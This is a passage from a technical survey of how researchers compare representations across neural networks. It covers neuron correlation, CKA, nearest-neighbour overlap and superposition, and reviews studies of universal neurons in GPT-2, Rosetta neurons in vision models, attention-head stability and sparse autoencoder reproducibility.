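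Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 300 of them in use. Then at least 300 neurons, or 30 percent, have an exact partner in the other network. Some of the other 700 may have partners too, because the theorem matches every neuron the network uses, and a network can use more than the minimum. The rest may never switch between on and off, or may feed into nothing, and those can be anything the linear map allows.

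The weak point of the argument is its assumption that a linear map connects the two networks in both directions. Under this assumption, anything one network holds can be recovered as a weighted sum of the other's units. The networks with the unused "black" and "faces left" units fail this condition, since no weighted sum of one network's activations gives the other's extra unit. The theorem therefore assumes that neither network has private features and concludes that the used neurons then match one by one. It does not show that a task keeps private features out of a layer.

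Real networks are never exactly aligned, and Yamins and Nayebi also give a version of the theorem that allows for error. In the example, the guaranteed number of approximate matches becomes 300 minus (e/κ)², where e combines the errors of the two linear maps and κ is a constant that depends on the family of networks and on how close a match must be. An error ten times as large as κ reduces the guarantee to 200 neurons, and an error above about 17 times κ reduces it to zero. They have not calculated κ for any standard design, so the formula cannot yet predict what two trained networks will have in common.

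The value of m is uncertain too. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that m/d is often "not tiny, and may be moderate or high", because networks are modest in width compared with the breadth of their tasks and because language models keep improving as they grow. They propose to estimate m by pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers. But m is the minimum over all possible networks. If a network succeeds with 300 neurons, then m is at most 300, but the guarantee requires a lower bound on m. A narrower network that fails is only weak evidence for such a bound, since a different training run might have succeeded. The value of m also depends on the required loss. A wide network that only just reaches that loss may need nearly all its neurons, and a more lenient requirement would lower m for the same network.

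Two networks can get a perfect matching score even when their neurons' activations differ. The weighted sums in the two tent networks are exact negatives of each other, which the theorem counts as a match, so all three neurons have partners. But after the nonlinearity, the middle neuron's activations at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are (0, 0, 0, 1, 2) in one network and (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) in the other, a correlation of −0.56. Someone matching neurons by their activations would call these two features unrelated.

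Yamins and Nayebi also try to explain why networks should be weakly aligned at all. They prove that if two networks agree at their last layer up to a linear map, the agreement generally extends back through the earlier layers, which they call zippering. The proof requires each of these layers to be minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron duplicates or cancels out others, so it does not cover networks with redundant features. The result also has exceptions, though weights drawn at random would almost never be among them. Trained weights are not drawn at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training favours the exceptions, though they see no immediate reason why it should.

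In the experiment that suggested the name, Thobani and colleagues trained several image classifiers of the same design from different seeds and measured how well a linear map could predict one network's layers from another's. The prediction was good before each nonlinearity, much worse after it, and good again once the next layer had applied its weights. Yamins and Nayebi infer that the activations after each nonlinearity contain variation specific to the seed, and that the next layer's weights remove it. If so, ordinary training does leave seed-specific content in hidden layers, and later layers discard much of it, as expected from the objection to the Platonic argument.

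The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yamins and Nayebi adopt the split into an essential and an auxiliary part, and accept that the auxiliary part can dominate a comparison of Gram matrices between networks that compute the same function. They recommend removing it before the comparison. The dispute is over how close trained networks are to minimal, which none of the proofs can settle.

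### How far this is from a trained transformer

The transformer, the design behind current language models, stacks many layers, each with attention heads, which move information between words, and an ordinary layer of neurons. The linear networks have neither nonlinearities nor attention, and the networks that Theiss and colleagues study have a single hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their catalogue covers every way to preserve a function even in those networks, and it leaves out changes that involve several layers at once. For example, one layer of a deep network can lose a distinction that no later layer needs. The catalogue therefore probably understates how much a deep network's representation can vary while its function stays the same.

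The theory also assumes that two networks agree on every possible input, whereas two training runs agree only approximately, and mainly on inputs like the training data. Training also does not minimize the size of the weights while holding the function fixed. The usual loss for classifiers and language models rewards confidence. In the XOR networks, it keeps falling as the weights grow, and no finite weights bring it to zero. Weight decay counteracts this growth, so the function and the size of the weights change together, and where they settle depends on the strength of the decay. Minimum-norm selection describes what a small preference for small weights would do if everything else stayed fixed.

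The mirror-image problem does carry over to GPT-2, whose neurons use GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. As with ReLU, GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so a transformer could build a tent-like function from three neurons or from their mirror images.

Yamins and Nayebi extend their argument to transformers. They find that linear agreement between two models should force a match between individual neurons in the ordinary layers, and between attention heads, apart from harmless differences in how a head stores its information internally. It should not force a match in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, because no nonlinearity acts on the stream's separate coordinates and a feature need not line up with any one of them. Two models could therefore match on every neuron and attention head without sharing any coordinate of the residual stream.

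## What counts as the same feature in two networks

Two models whose residual streams share no coordinate can still store the same features. Whether such models have everything in common or nothing depends on the rule for matching them. Researchers use five kinds of rule, which run roughly from strict to loose:

- Each neuron needs a partner neuron in the other network whose activations rise and fall with its own.
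- Each feature direction needs a partner direction.
- Each group of neurons needs a partner group that spans the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of either group's activations reproduce the other's.
- Both networks must place all pairs of inputs at the same relative distances, which is what CKA measures.
- Each input must have the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

### A rotation of 45 degrees

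Two networks process four pictures: large and bright, large and dark, small and bright, and small and dark. In the plain network, one unit stores size and another stores brightness, each as 1 or −1, so the pictures have activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The rotated network stores size and brightness along axes turned by 45 degrees, so one unit holds (size + brightness)/√2 and the other holds (brightness − size)/√2. Its activations for the same pictures are (1.41, 0), (0, −1.41), (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 0).

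The usual score for two neurons a and b is the correlation of their activations over a set of test inputs:

r = average of (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b), divided by (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of b).

For the size unit and the sum unit, r = (1.41 + 0 + 0 + 1.41)/4 = 0.71. The other three pairings give 0.71 or −0.71, so no neuron in the plain network exactly matches a neuron in the other network.

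The score for two directions d and e is their cosine, d · e / (|d| |e|). In the plane of the plain network, the rotated axes are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each has a cosine of 0.71 or −0.71 with each plain axis. Cosine and correlation agree here because size and brightness vary equally and independently in the four pictures. If large pictures were usually bright, with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between the size unit and the sum unit would rise to 0.89 while the cosine stayed at 0.71. So a correlation depends partly on the test pictures. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same worry more generally. An internal state that varies with dogs also varies with whatever usually accompanies dogs, so matching activations do not establish what either network represents. They would also look at what the rest of each network does with the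 state.

Cosines can only compare directions that lie in the same space. Two dictionaries trained on one network's activations share a space, but two separately trained networks do not. Renumbering one network's units would change the cosines without changing what the network computes. For separate networks, researchers can compare feature activations instead. If a sparse autoencoder found the size direction in each network, the two size features would correlate at 1, although no two neurons do.

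The subspace rule gives a full match, since size = (sum unit − difference unit)/√2 and brightness = (sum unit + difference unit)/√2. CKA gives a full match too. If K and L are the Gram matrices of the two networks, computed after subtracting each unit's average,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

A rotation preserves inner products, so K = L and CKA = 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA for comparing networks, gives an equivalent formula whose numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. In the example, the numerator is 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the denominator is also 2, so the layer gets a perfect score even though each pair of neurons matches only moderately well.

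The last rule uses mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, let N(i) be its k nearest inputs in one network and M(i) its k nearest in the other. The score is

overlap = average over i of (number of inputs in both N(i) and M(i)) / k.

With k = 2, each picture's neighbours in both networks are the two pictures that differ from it in one property, so the overlap is 1.

Tripling one unit's activations gives two more networks to compare with the plain one, and the rules differ on these in other ways.

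| Score against the plain network | Rotated | Size unit tripled | Rotated, then one unit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation for each neuron | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Subspace match | full | full | full |
| CKA | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Overlap of two nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should not ignore the tripling, even though later layers can undo it, because training is sensitive to scale and because networks trained from different random weights agree on the directions along which their activations vary most. They also prove that a score that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent units as there are test inputs. With 1,000 pictures and 1,000 independent units, weighted sums of the activations can reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers, so a trained network and an untrained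 one would fully match under the subspace rule.

### Thresholds, partners and chance

To count shared neurons, researchers must choose a correlation threshold. The rotated network shares both of its neurons with the plain one at a threshold of 0.7 and neither at 0.75. The squared correlation is the fraction of one neuron's variance that the other accounts for, so a threshold of 0.7 requires about half the variance and a threshold of 0.5 only a quarter.

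How impressive a score is depends on what chance alone would produce. In two dimensions, any direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular axes, because one axis always lies within 45 degrees of its line. For a random rotation, the better match averages 0.90. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 25,000 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.15. Chance correlations also depend on the number of inputs. With 100 independent inputs and 3,000 unrelated candidate neurons, the best correlation would be about 0.35. With a million inputs, chance contributes almost nothing, but even an untrained network preserves some of the inputs' structure, which can also produce correlations. For this reason, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) included sparse autoencoders with random weights as a baseline in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations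 reveals hidden alignment*.

For scores that compare inputs, the natural baseline is to pair up the inputs at random. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score that results. For m inputs, it is k/(m − 1) for neighbour overlap and

√(p × q)/(m − 1)

for CKA, where p and q are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two networks. This number equals the count of directions if activations vary equally along all of them, and is smaller if a few directions dominate. Chance overlap is therefore the same whatever the networks. With 1,024 pictures, chance CKA is 0.01 if both networks have ten effective dimensions and 0.10 if both have a hundred, so a model that spreads its activations more widely gets a higher score for nothing. A corrected version of CKA has an average of zero under random pairing. With only four pictures, chance overlap at k = 2 is 0.67,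 so the 0.75 in the table is hardly evidence of anything.

A count also depends on whether two neurons may share a partner. Suppose one network has a single "animal" unit and the other has two copies of it. Under many-to-one matching, both copies find a partner. Under one-to-one matching, one copy is left over and gets paired with an unrelated unit, so redundancy looks like disagreement. Many-to-one matching instead hides redundancy, and its result depends on which network we start from. For example, all the neurons of a narrow layer may have partners in a wide one while most of the wide layer's neurons have none. The soft matching that Longon and colleagues use lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners but gives every neuron in a layer the same total weight, which makes the score symmetric even when the widths differ.

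### From single neurons to groups

The rotation example is a simplified version of what Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, found in real networks. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random weights, and all four reached nearly the same accuracy, 58.65 to 58.84 percent. They then compared two copies over a large set of photographs, matching each neuron in one with the most correlated neuron in the other and allowing neurons to share a partner. In the first layer, 17 percent of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers, the figures were 37, 63, 92 and 75 percent. Some of the best pairs were nearly identical, so the networks were partly alike. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, gave much the same pairs.

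One-to-one matching often did much worse than many-to-one matching for the neurons on which the two methods disagreed. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when networks use different numbers of neurons for the same subspace. If one network has six neurons for human faces and another has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth without a partner, even though the other network's five neurons can reproduce the information it carries.

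To test for shared subspaces, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. The predictions needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, and the penalty modestly reduced their accuracy. The researchers concluded that the networks have small subspaces in common but span them with different basis vectors, much as the plain and rotated networks do. The evidence comes only from these two layers, though. In the next three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

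*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu et al., 2018) gives an exact definition of matching groups. It represents each neuron as the vector of its activations over all test inputs. Two groups match with tolerance ε if weighted sums of the neurons in either group can reproduce every neuron in the other with an error of at most ε times the norm of that neuron's vector. In the rotation example, the two pairs match at ε = 0, but a single neuron from one network matches a single neuron from the other only when ε is at least 0.71.

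To find everything that matches, Wang and colleagues start with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly delete any that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce, until every neuron left can be reproduced. They also look for the smallest groups that match. Many one-to-one matches would mean that the networks had learned the same neurons, while matches only between very large groups would mean that the neurons correspond collectively but not individually.

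Wang and colleagues applied subspace matching to several designs of image classifier, with five random starts each. In most convolutional layers very few neurons matched, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the input and the output sometimes matched better, which they attributed to all the networks having the same inputs and correct answers. Even in those layers, small matching groups were rare. They did not claim that the networks had learned different things, and they left open the possibility that subspace matching is the wrong measure.

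The matching test used by Wang and colleagues seems unforgiving. Suppose that a tenth of every neuron's variance is noise peculiar to its network, and the rest is shared. The error in reproducing a neuron is then about 0.32 of the length of its activation vector, so no neuron matches at ε = 0.3 and all of them match at ε = 0.35. Wang and colleagues also took most activations after the nonlinearity, where Yamins and Nayebi locate much of the variation between seeds. CKA is more forgiving because it gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues found that it could reliably identify which layers correspond in networks with different random initializations.

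### The same features in a different superposition

Superposition makes matching harder still. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and a neuron in another mixes that feature equally with n − 1 others, their correlation is only 1/√n, as Longon and colleagues show. That is 0.71 for two features (as in the rotation), 0.58 for three and 0.25 for sixteen. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the highest correlation between their neurons is 0.5.

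They also trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, changing only the seed. When they compared neurons on only the features that both networks had stored, almost no neuron had a partner in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. They then matched sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. The scores rose sharply for 16 and 32 neurons, where the two networks shared many features, but fell for 8, possibly because the two networks stored mostly different features.

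CKA is unaffected by rotation, but two superpositions of the same features are usually not rotations of each other, so CKA can score them as different. For example, two networks might arrange the same five features in a pentagon, ordered so that neighbours in one are never neighbours in the other. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, CKA is the cosine between the two tables of inner products between feature directions. The five diagonal entries contribute 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 to its numerator. In each of the other twenty, the features are neighbours in one network (inner product 0.31) but not in the other (−0.81), so together they contribute 20 × 0.31 × (−0.81) = −5. CKA is therefore 0, even though the two networks store exactly the same features.

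Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out the general case for n features in m neurons with independent random directions. The table of overlaps in each network has n diagonal entries equal to 1, which agree between networks. It also has about n² other entries, with an average square of 1/m, and these are unrelated between networks and cancel out. So

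CKA ≈ n / (n + n²/m) = m / (m + n),

which is close to m/n when there are many more features than neurons. Two networks that each store the same 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons would score about 0.09.

Comparing scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. By the same arithmetic, two networks with 5,000 neurons each that share only half of their 10,000 features score 0.17, nearly twice as much as the smaller pair that shares them all. Liu, Issa and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. The features can still be recovered exactly from the activations if few enough are present in any one input. When the researchers trained sparse autoencoders to recover known features from simulated activations, agreement between the networks returned to nearly 1, measured by how well one network's recovered features predicted the other's activations.

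They found a milder version of this effect in DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models. In most comparisons, one model's dictionary features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because they trained the autoencoders jointly, rewarding codes that could reconstruct either model's activations, and this training may itself have made the two models' features more alike.

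The formula probably overstates the drop in CKA in trained networks. Even the lowest CKA that Bansal and colleagues found between their self-supervised and supervised networks was far above 0.09. Perhaps those networks are less compressed, or a few strong features dominate their scores. Networks trained on similar data may also arrange their features in similar ways, a case that Liu, Issa and colleagues exclude. Still, we can't tell from a low CKA alone whether two networks store different features or the same features in different arrangements.

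### Which rules imply which

Shi and colleagues put the rules that compare inputs into a formal order. One rule is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. For exact agreement, from strongest to weakest, the main chain is:

1. all distances between inputs;
2. all distances, up to a common scale (this is CKA = 1);
3. the order of all distances, from smallest to largest;
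4. the order of the other inputs by their distance from each input;
5. the k nearest neighbours of each input.

The order of all distances between inputs also determines their minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. But two networks can have the same tree and different neighbours, or the reverse.

The second and third rules can give very different results. Suppose one network puts 512 pictures of animals very close to one point and 512 pictures of vehicles very close to another, while a second network places all 1,024 pictures almost equally far apart. The second network can still keep every distance in the same order as the first, with any two animals slightly closer together than an animal and a vehicle. Every input then has the same neighbours in both networks, yet CKA is about 0.03, the same as random pairing would give.

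The ordering holds for exact agreement, but it can fail once we allow a tolerance, as any comparison of real networks must. Suppose both networks keep animals and vehicles far apart but arrange the pictures within each class in unrelated ways. CKA is then close to 1, because the distance between the classes dominates it, while the overlap of ten nearest neighbours is only about 0.02. Shi and colleagues therefore include the tolerance, the number of neighbours, the number of inputs and the choice of layers in their definition of a rule. The number of inputs matters because ten neighbours are the nearest 1 percent of a thousand pictures but the nearest 0.001 percent of a million, which is a much finer test.

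Matching subspaces is a looser criterion than CKA = 1. It doesn't belong on the chain, though, because the network that was rotated and then tripled has the same subspace as the plain one but different neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that training can produce this kind of gap in linear autoencoders, which are linear networks that learn to reproduce their input. Two runs that start from different random weights and reach the lowest possible error on the same data span the same subspace, but their CKA is below 1 with probability one. Weight decay removes the difference and gives both runs the same distances, much as the smallest-weight solutions of Braun and colleagues have a single Gram matrix.

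Neuron matching lies outside the scheme because the scheme's rules all start from the Gram matrix, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Two networks with identical neurons in a different order pass every rule on the chain, but two networks whose matched neurons have a correlation of 1 may fail some of them, as in the example of the tripled size unit.

Shi and colleagues use the ordering to explain why studies have reached different conclusions about whether larger models agree more. The Platonic hypothesis belongs at the top of the ordering, because its idealised learners agree on all distances. Huh and colleagues' evidence from captioned pictures comes from the neighbour rule at the bottom, and even a perfect neighbour score would not show that two networks agree on all distances.

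## Neurons that recur across independently trained networks

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the first large count of matching neurons in language models, compared models that differ only in their seeds. Such models should have more neurons in common than models that also differ in design or data, so Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues chose them to set a rough upper limit for less similar models. They used a public replication of GPT-2 with five training runs at each of two sizes, small and medium, and then repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

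### Counting shared neurons in GPT-2

For each model size, Gurnee and colleagues took one run as the reference and ran 100 million tokens of text through all five. They correlated every neuron in the reference run with every neuron in each of the other four. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of runs involves about 9.7 billion correlations. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the researchers kept only the running totals needed to compute the correlations.

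Each neuron's best correlation then had to beat a baseline. To get one, they multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer, and looked for the neuron's best match among the resulting mixed units. The mixed units carry the same information as the layer's neurons, so a neuron that matches them equally well has no real partner. The score is the excess correlation:

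excess = average over the other runs of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixed unit).

A neuron counts as universal if its excess is above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best partners have an average correlation of 0.75, and whose best mixed units average 0.2, has an excess of 0.55 and is therefore universal. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled reason to choose 0.5.

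| Model | Neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,250 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

For GPT-2 medium, the paper also gives an exact count of 1,253 neurons that pass, or 1.27 percent. By either figure, more than 95 percent of the neurons in each model fail the test, even though the conditions were chosen to favour a match.

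GPT-2 small has an unusually large share of universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third of its share. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examines the effect of size in much larger models.

Neurons that match in one other run tend to match in all of them. For each universal neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found its best correlation in each of the other runs, then compared the highest of these values with the lowest. The average difference was only about 0.1. So the same small group of neurons recurs across runs, as the idea of a shared core requires. If each pair of runs shared a different few neurons, the total could be just as large, but it would be much weaker evidence that the task fixes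 anything. Matching neurons also tend to sit at similar depths in their networks.

### What the shared neurons respond to

To find out what the universal neurons do, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test sorts tokens into two groups, such as those with and without a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation this grouping explains. If a neuron has one constant activation on tokens with a digit and another on all other tokens, the grouping explains all of the variance.

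Neurons in the most common family each respond to a particular word or piece of a word, and most are in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron of this kind. Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons respond only to a token's position in the text and are concentrated in the first three layers.

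Syntax neurons occur throughout the network and respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms. Others respond to topics and contexts, including medical text, places in Canada or Japan, and non-English text. These semantic neurons were the hardest to classify automatically, so there are probably more of them than the tests identified.

Any model of English text would need much of the information on this list, and GPT-2 receives some of it, each token's identity and position, directly as input. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find neurons devoted to position, and suggest that the word neurons work as an extension of the model's input vocabulary. So part of the shared core may recur because every run reads the same tokens, and its recurrence is weak evidence that the runs have reached the same understanding of the world.

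Many universal neurons have near-duplicates within their own network. For example, GPT-2 medium has 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The matching rule lets several neurons share one partner, so every duplicate counts, and there are fewer distinct shared features than universal neurons. Very few duplicates have the same weights, however. Gurnee and colleagues think that the duplicates may agree on common inputs while each also responds to its own rarer ones, or that the network may average several noisy estimates of one feature. They also consider weight decay as a cause, but at least for ReLU neurons, decay does not favour copies.

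The weights show a regularity that doesn't appear in correlations between individual neurons. Some neurons in the later layers raise the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others lower the probability of such a set, and a third kind raises the probability of one part of the vocabulary and lowers that of the rest. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about the middle of the network until close to the end, where neurons that lower them suddenly become much more common. All five runs have nearly the same profile, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters have a similar one. Training therefore seems to fix roughly how many neurons of each kind a layer has, even though few of those neurons have a counterpart in another run.

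### When shared neurons appear, and what happens without them

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured excess correlation in the five runs of GPT-2 small at 25, 50 and 75 percent of training. They used 5 million tokens and varied the threshold.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
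| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the middle threshold, the share of universal neurons after a quarter of training is 83 percent of the share after three quarters. It rises by 0.8 percentage points between the first two checkpoints and by 0.15 between the last two, so longer training of the same kind would probably not make most neurons universal. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier count of 4.16 percent, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of runs separately, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four pairs before applying the threshold.

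The threshold affects the share of neurons that count as recurring far more than the stage of training does. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five. There is no clear gap between neurons that recur and neurons that do not, and the "1 to 5 percent" figure reflects one choice of threshold.

More than 80 percent of the neurons that are universal at one checkpoint are still universal at the next. In the last two of the twelve layers, more than 90 percent remain universal, while the layers just before the middle lose more. Since at least 80 percent of the 5.56 percent are still universal at the last checkpoint, at most about a fifth of the universal neurons there are new. Some of this turnover may matter little, because a neuron whose excess falls from 0.51 to 0.49 has hardly changed.

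Nandan and colleagues also ablated neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons raised the loss and shifted the predicted probabilities substantially. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer, where many of the word neurons are. Removing non-universal neurons made little difference.

Nandan and colleagues report that GPT-2 small's predictions barely change when they remove all the non-universal neurons. If that is right, the model can do without about 94 percent of its neurons and has enormous surplus capacity. But they also call the non-universal neurons controls, so they may have removed only a sample about as large as the universal group. In that case, the result would show only that a universal neuron matters more than a typical one. That would be unsurprising, because universal neurons tend to have large weights and deleting one removes more of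 the layer's output. The stronger claim needs to be replicated before it can be relied on heavily.

### Units shared by different kinds of vision model

All these models had the same design and training data. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that recur across models that differ much more. Their eight vision models include one trained to name the object in a picture, one trained to match pictures with captions, one trained to fill in hidden patches, and three generators, which produce pictures from random noise.

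A unit in such a model has an activation at each position in the picture, so its response is a map. Dravid and colleagues had a generator produce 1,600 pictures and fed them to the other models. They rescaled the maps to a common size and computed the correlation between units over all positions and pictures. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. A Rosetta neuron is a unit of the generator that has such a partner in every other model compared. The generator often has several units for the same thing, so the researchers also matched its units with one another and grouped the duplicates.

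The matching procedure typically yielded about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, these include the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. The procedure used no labels for these parts.

The researchers then used the matches to control the generator. They took a photograph and searched for the noise input that would make the generator reproduce it, with and without requiring the matched units to respond as their partners do. Across 5,000 photographs, the requirement raised peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42. With a generator of cat pictures, they could produce a cat in the same pose as a dog in a photograph. This supports the view that the matched units encode corresponding things, since chance correlations would not help control the generator.

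Still, the study shows that shared units exist, but not how common they are. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so two units can be each other's closest match and still respond quite differently. All the pictures also came from the generator, so the matches could not include any concept it cannot draw. Fifty concepts is few for models with thousands of units each, but the test is demanding because a concept needs its own unit in every model.

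### Attention heads

Attention heads in a transformer avoid part of the matching problem. For each token in a text, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and draws information from them in proportion to their weights. These weights form a table with one row and one column per token. Given the same text, two networks produce tables with the same rows and columns, so researchers can compare the tables directly even if the networks arrange their internal coordinates differently.

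In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 small language models to compare attention heads across training runs. The models covered 26 configurations with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. Each configuration was trained from 50 seeds, except those with 12 layers, which were trained from 5. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run, measuring similarity as the cosine between the two heads' attention tables, averaged over 100 prompts. A head's stability is the average of these best scores over all the other runs.

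In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability falls from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth and then recovers. Allowing a head to match heads in other layers raises the scores only slightly. The gap between the most and least stable layers is larger in deeper models and widest in those with 8 or 12 layers, where the least stable layer is 40 to 80 percent of the way through the network. The 12-layer models were also trained on a different, larger dataset, so depth may not be the only cause of their wider gap.

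A stability of 0.70 is weak evidence that heads match, because many heads put most of their weight on the first token whatever the text is, and this raises the cosine between them. Suppose one head gives the first of four tokens a weight of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, while another gives the first 0.7, the second 0.3 and the rest nothing. The cosine between them is 0.95, although they treat the last three tokens quite differently. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, Bali and colleagues do not subtract a chance baseline, so the level of the score is hard to interpret. The comparison between layers is more informative, but heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer. Each therefore has several potential partners in another run, and this alone would raise their scores.

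Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with AdamW, a version of the usual optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the error signal. This made attention heads clearly more stable in the models with 8 or 12 layers, and in all models that had attention heads but no ordinary neurons. Prediction accuracy hardly changed. The task therefore allowed several arrangements of heads, and weight decay narrowed the choice by favoring small weights. In most configurations, layers with larger weights in the part of the head that determines which tokens it attends to were also less stable, which fits this explanation.

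Bali and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within a layer, the heads that varied more between training runs tended to matter more, and increasingly so in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy. Nandan and colleagues found the reverse for neurons. Redundancy may explain part of the difference. A head with several near-copies in its layer is easy to match in another run, and removing it does little harm because the copies can do the same job.

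The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which Bali and colleagues take to mean that different sets of heads can add up to similar totals. The evidence is weaker than it appears because they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosines between attention tables, so a higher score for the residual stream does not imply closer agreement.

### Different features, or the same features in different neurons?

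The number of recurring neurons may be low because each run learns mostly features of its own, or because the runs learn much the same features and distribute them differently over their neurons. Only the first explanation would support the objection that tasks leave much of a representation open.

Gurnee and colleagues favour the view that neurons are the wrong unit to count, and the activations of non-universal neurons give this view some support. A universal neuron is usually off and occasionally strongly on, as we would expect if it represented one uncommon feature. The weighted input sums of the other neurons follow a bell curve almost exactly, as sums of many unrelated contributions do, so these neurons probably mix many features. But the curve would look the same whether those features were shared across networks or private to one, so we can't tell which they are from its shape alone.

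The matching rule would miss shared features in such mixtures. By Longon and colleagues' arithmetic, a neuron that mixes four features equally has a correlation of only 0.5 with a neuron devoted to one of them, so it fails the test once any positive baseline is subtracted. Such mixing could make the share of neurons counted as universal very small even if the two runs had every feature in common.

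Mixing has limits as an explanation, however. By the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi, if linear maps connected two runs both before and after the nonlinearity, the neurons that the runs use would have to match one to one. Since so few neurons match, either GPT-2's task requires only a small fraction of the neurons in a layer, or the layers are not linear transformations of each other. Both possibilities support the objection to the Platonic argument, because the first implies a large surplus capacity and the second implies that the two representations differ by more than a change of coordinates.

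This argument is suggestive at best, because the theorem guarantees less when the linear maps are inexact, as they would be between real runs. The theorem also counts mirror-image neurons as partners, but Gurnee and colleagues looked for positive correlations between activations, which would miss such pairs.

The attention heads provide some evidence of a real difference between runs. Rotating a network's internal coordinates doesn't change its attention patterns, so a poor choice of coordinates can't explain the dip in the middle layers. Two runs could still divide the same work differently among their heads, as they could divide features among neurons. The residual stream is stable, as we would expect if they did.

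The neuron counts therefore give only a lower bound on the size of the shared core. Gurnee and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with dictionary features in place of neurons. If the runs store the same features but mix them differently across neurons, most dictionary features should have counterparts in the other runs even though most neurons do not.

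## Dictionary features that recur when the dictionary is retrained on one model

Before we can compare dictionary features between models, as Gurnee and colleagues propose, we need to know how much a dictionary changes when it is retrained on one model. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same activations can give two different dictionaries. Several studies have tested this by changing only the autoencoder's seed while keeping the trained model fixed. Since the representation is the same each time, any difference between the dictionaries comes from the autoencoders. The resulting recurrence rates measure how reliable sparse autoencoders are, not how far models agree.

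### Two dictionaries for one model

Each dictionary feature in an autoencoder has encoder weights, which determine when and how strongly the feature is active, and decoder weights, which are the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero, on the output of the sixth layer of neurons in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and learned from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

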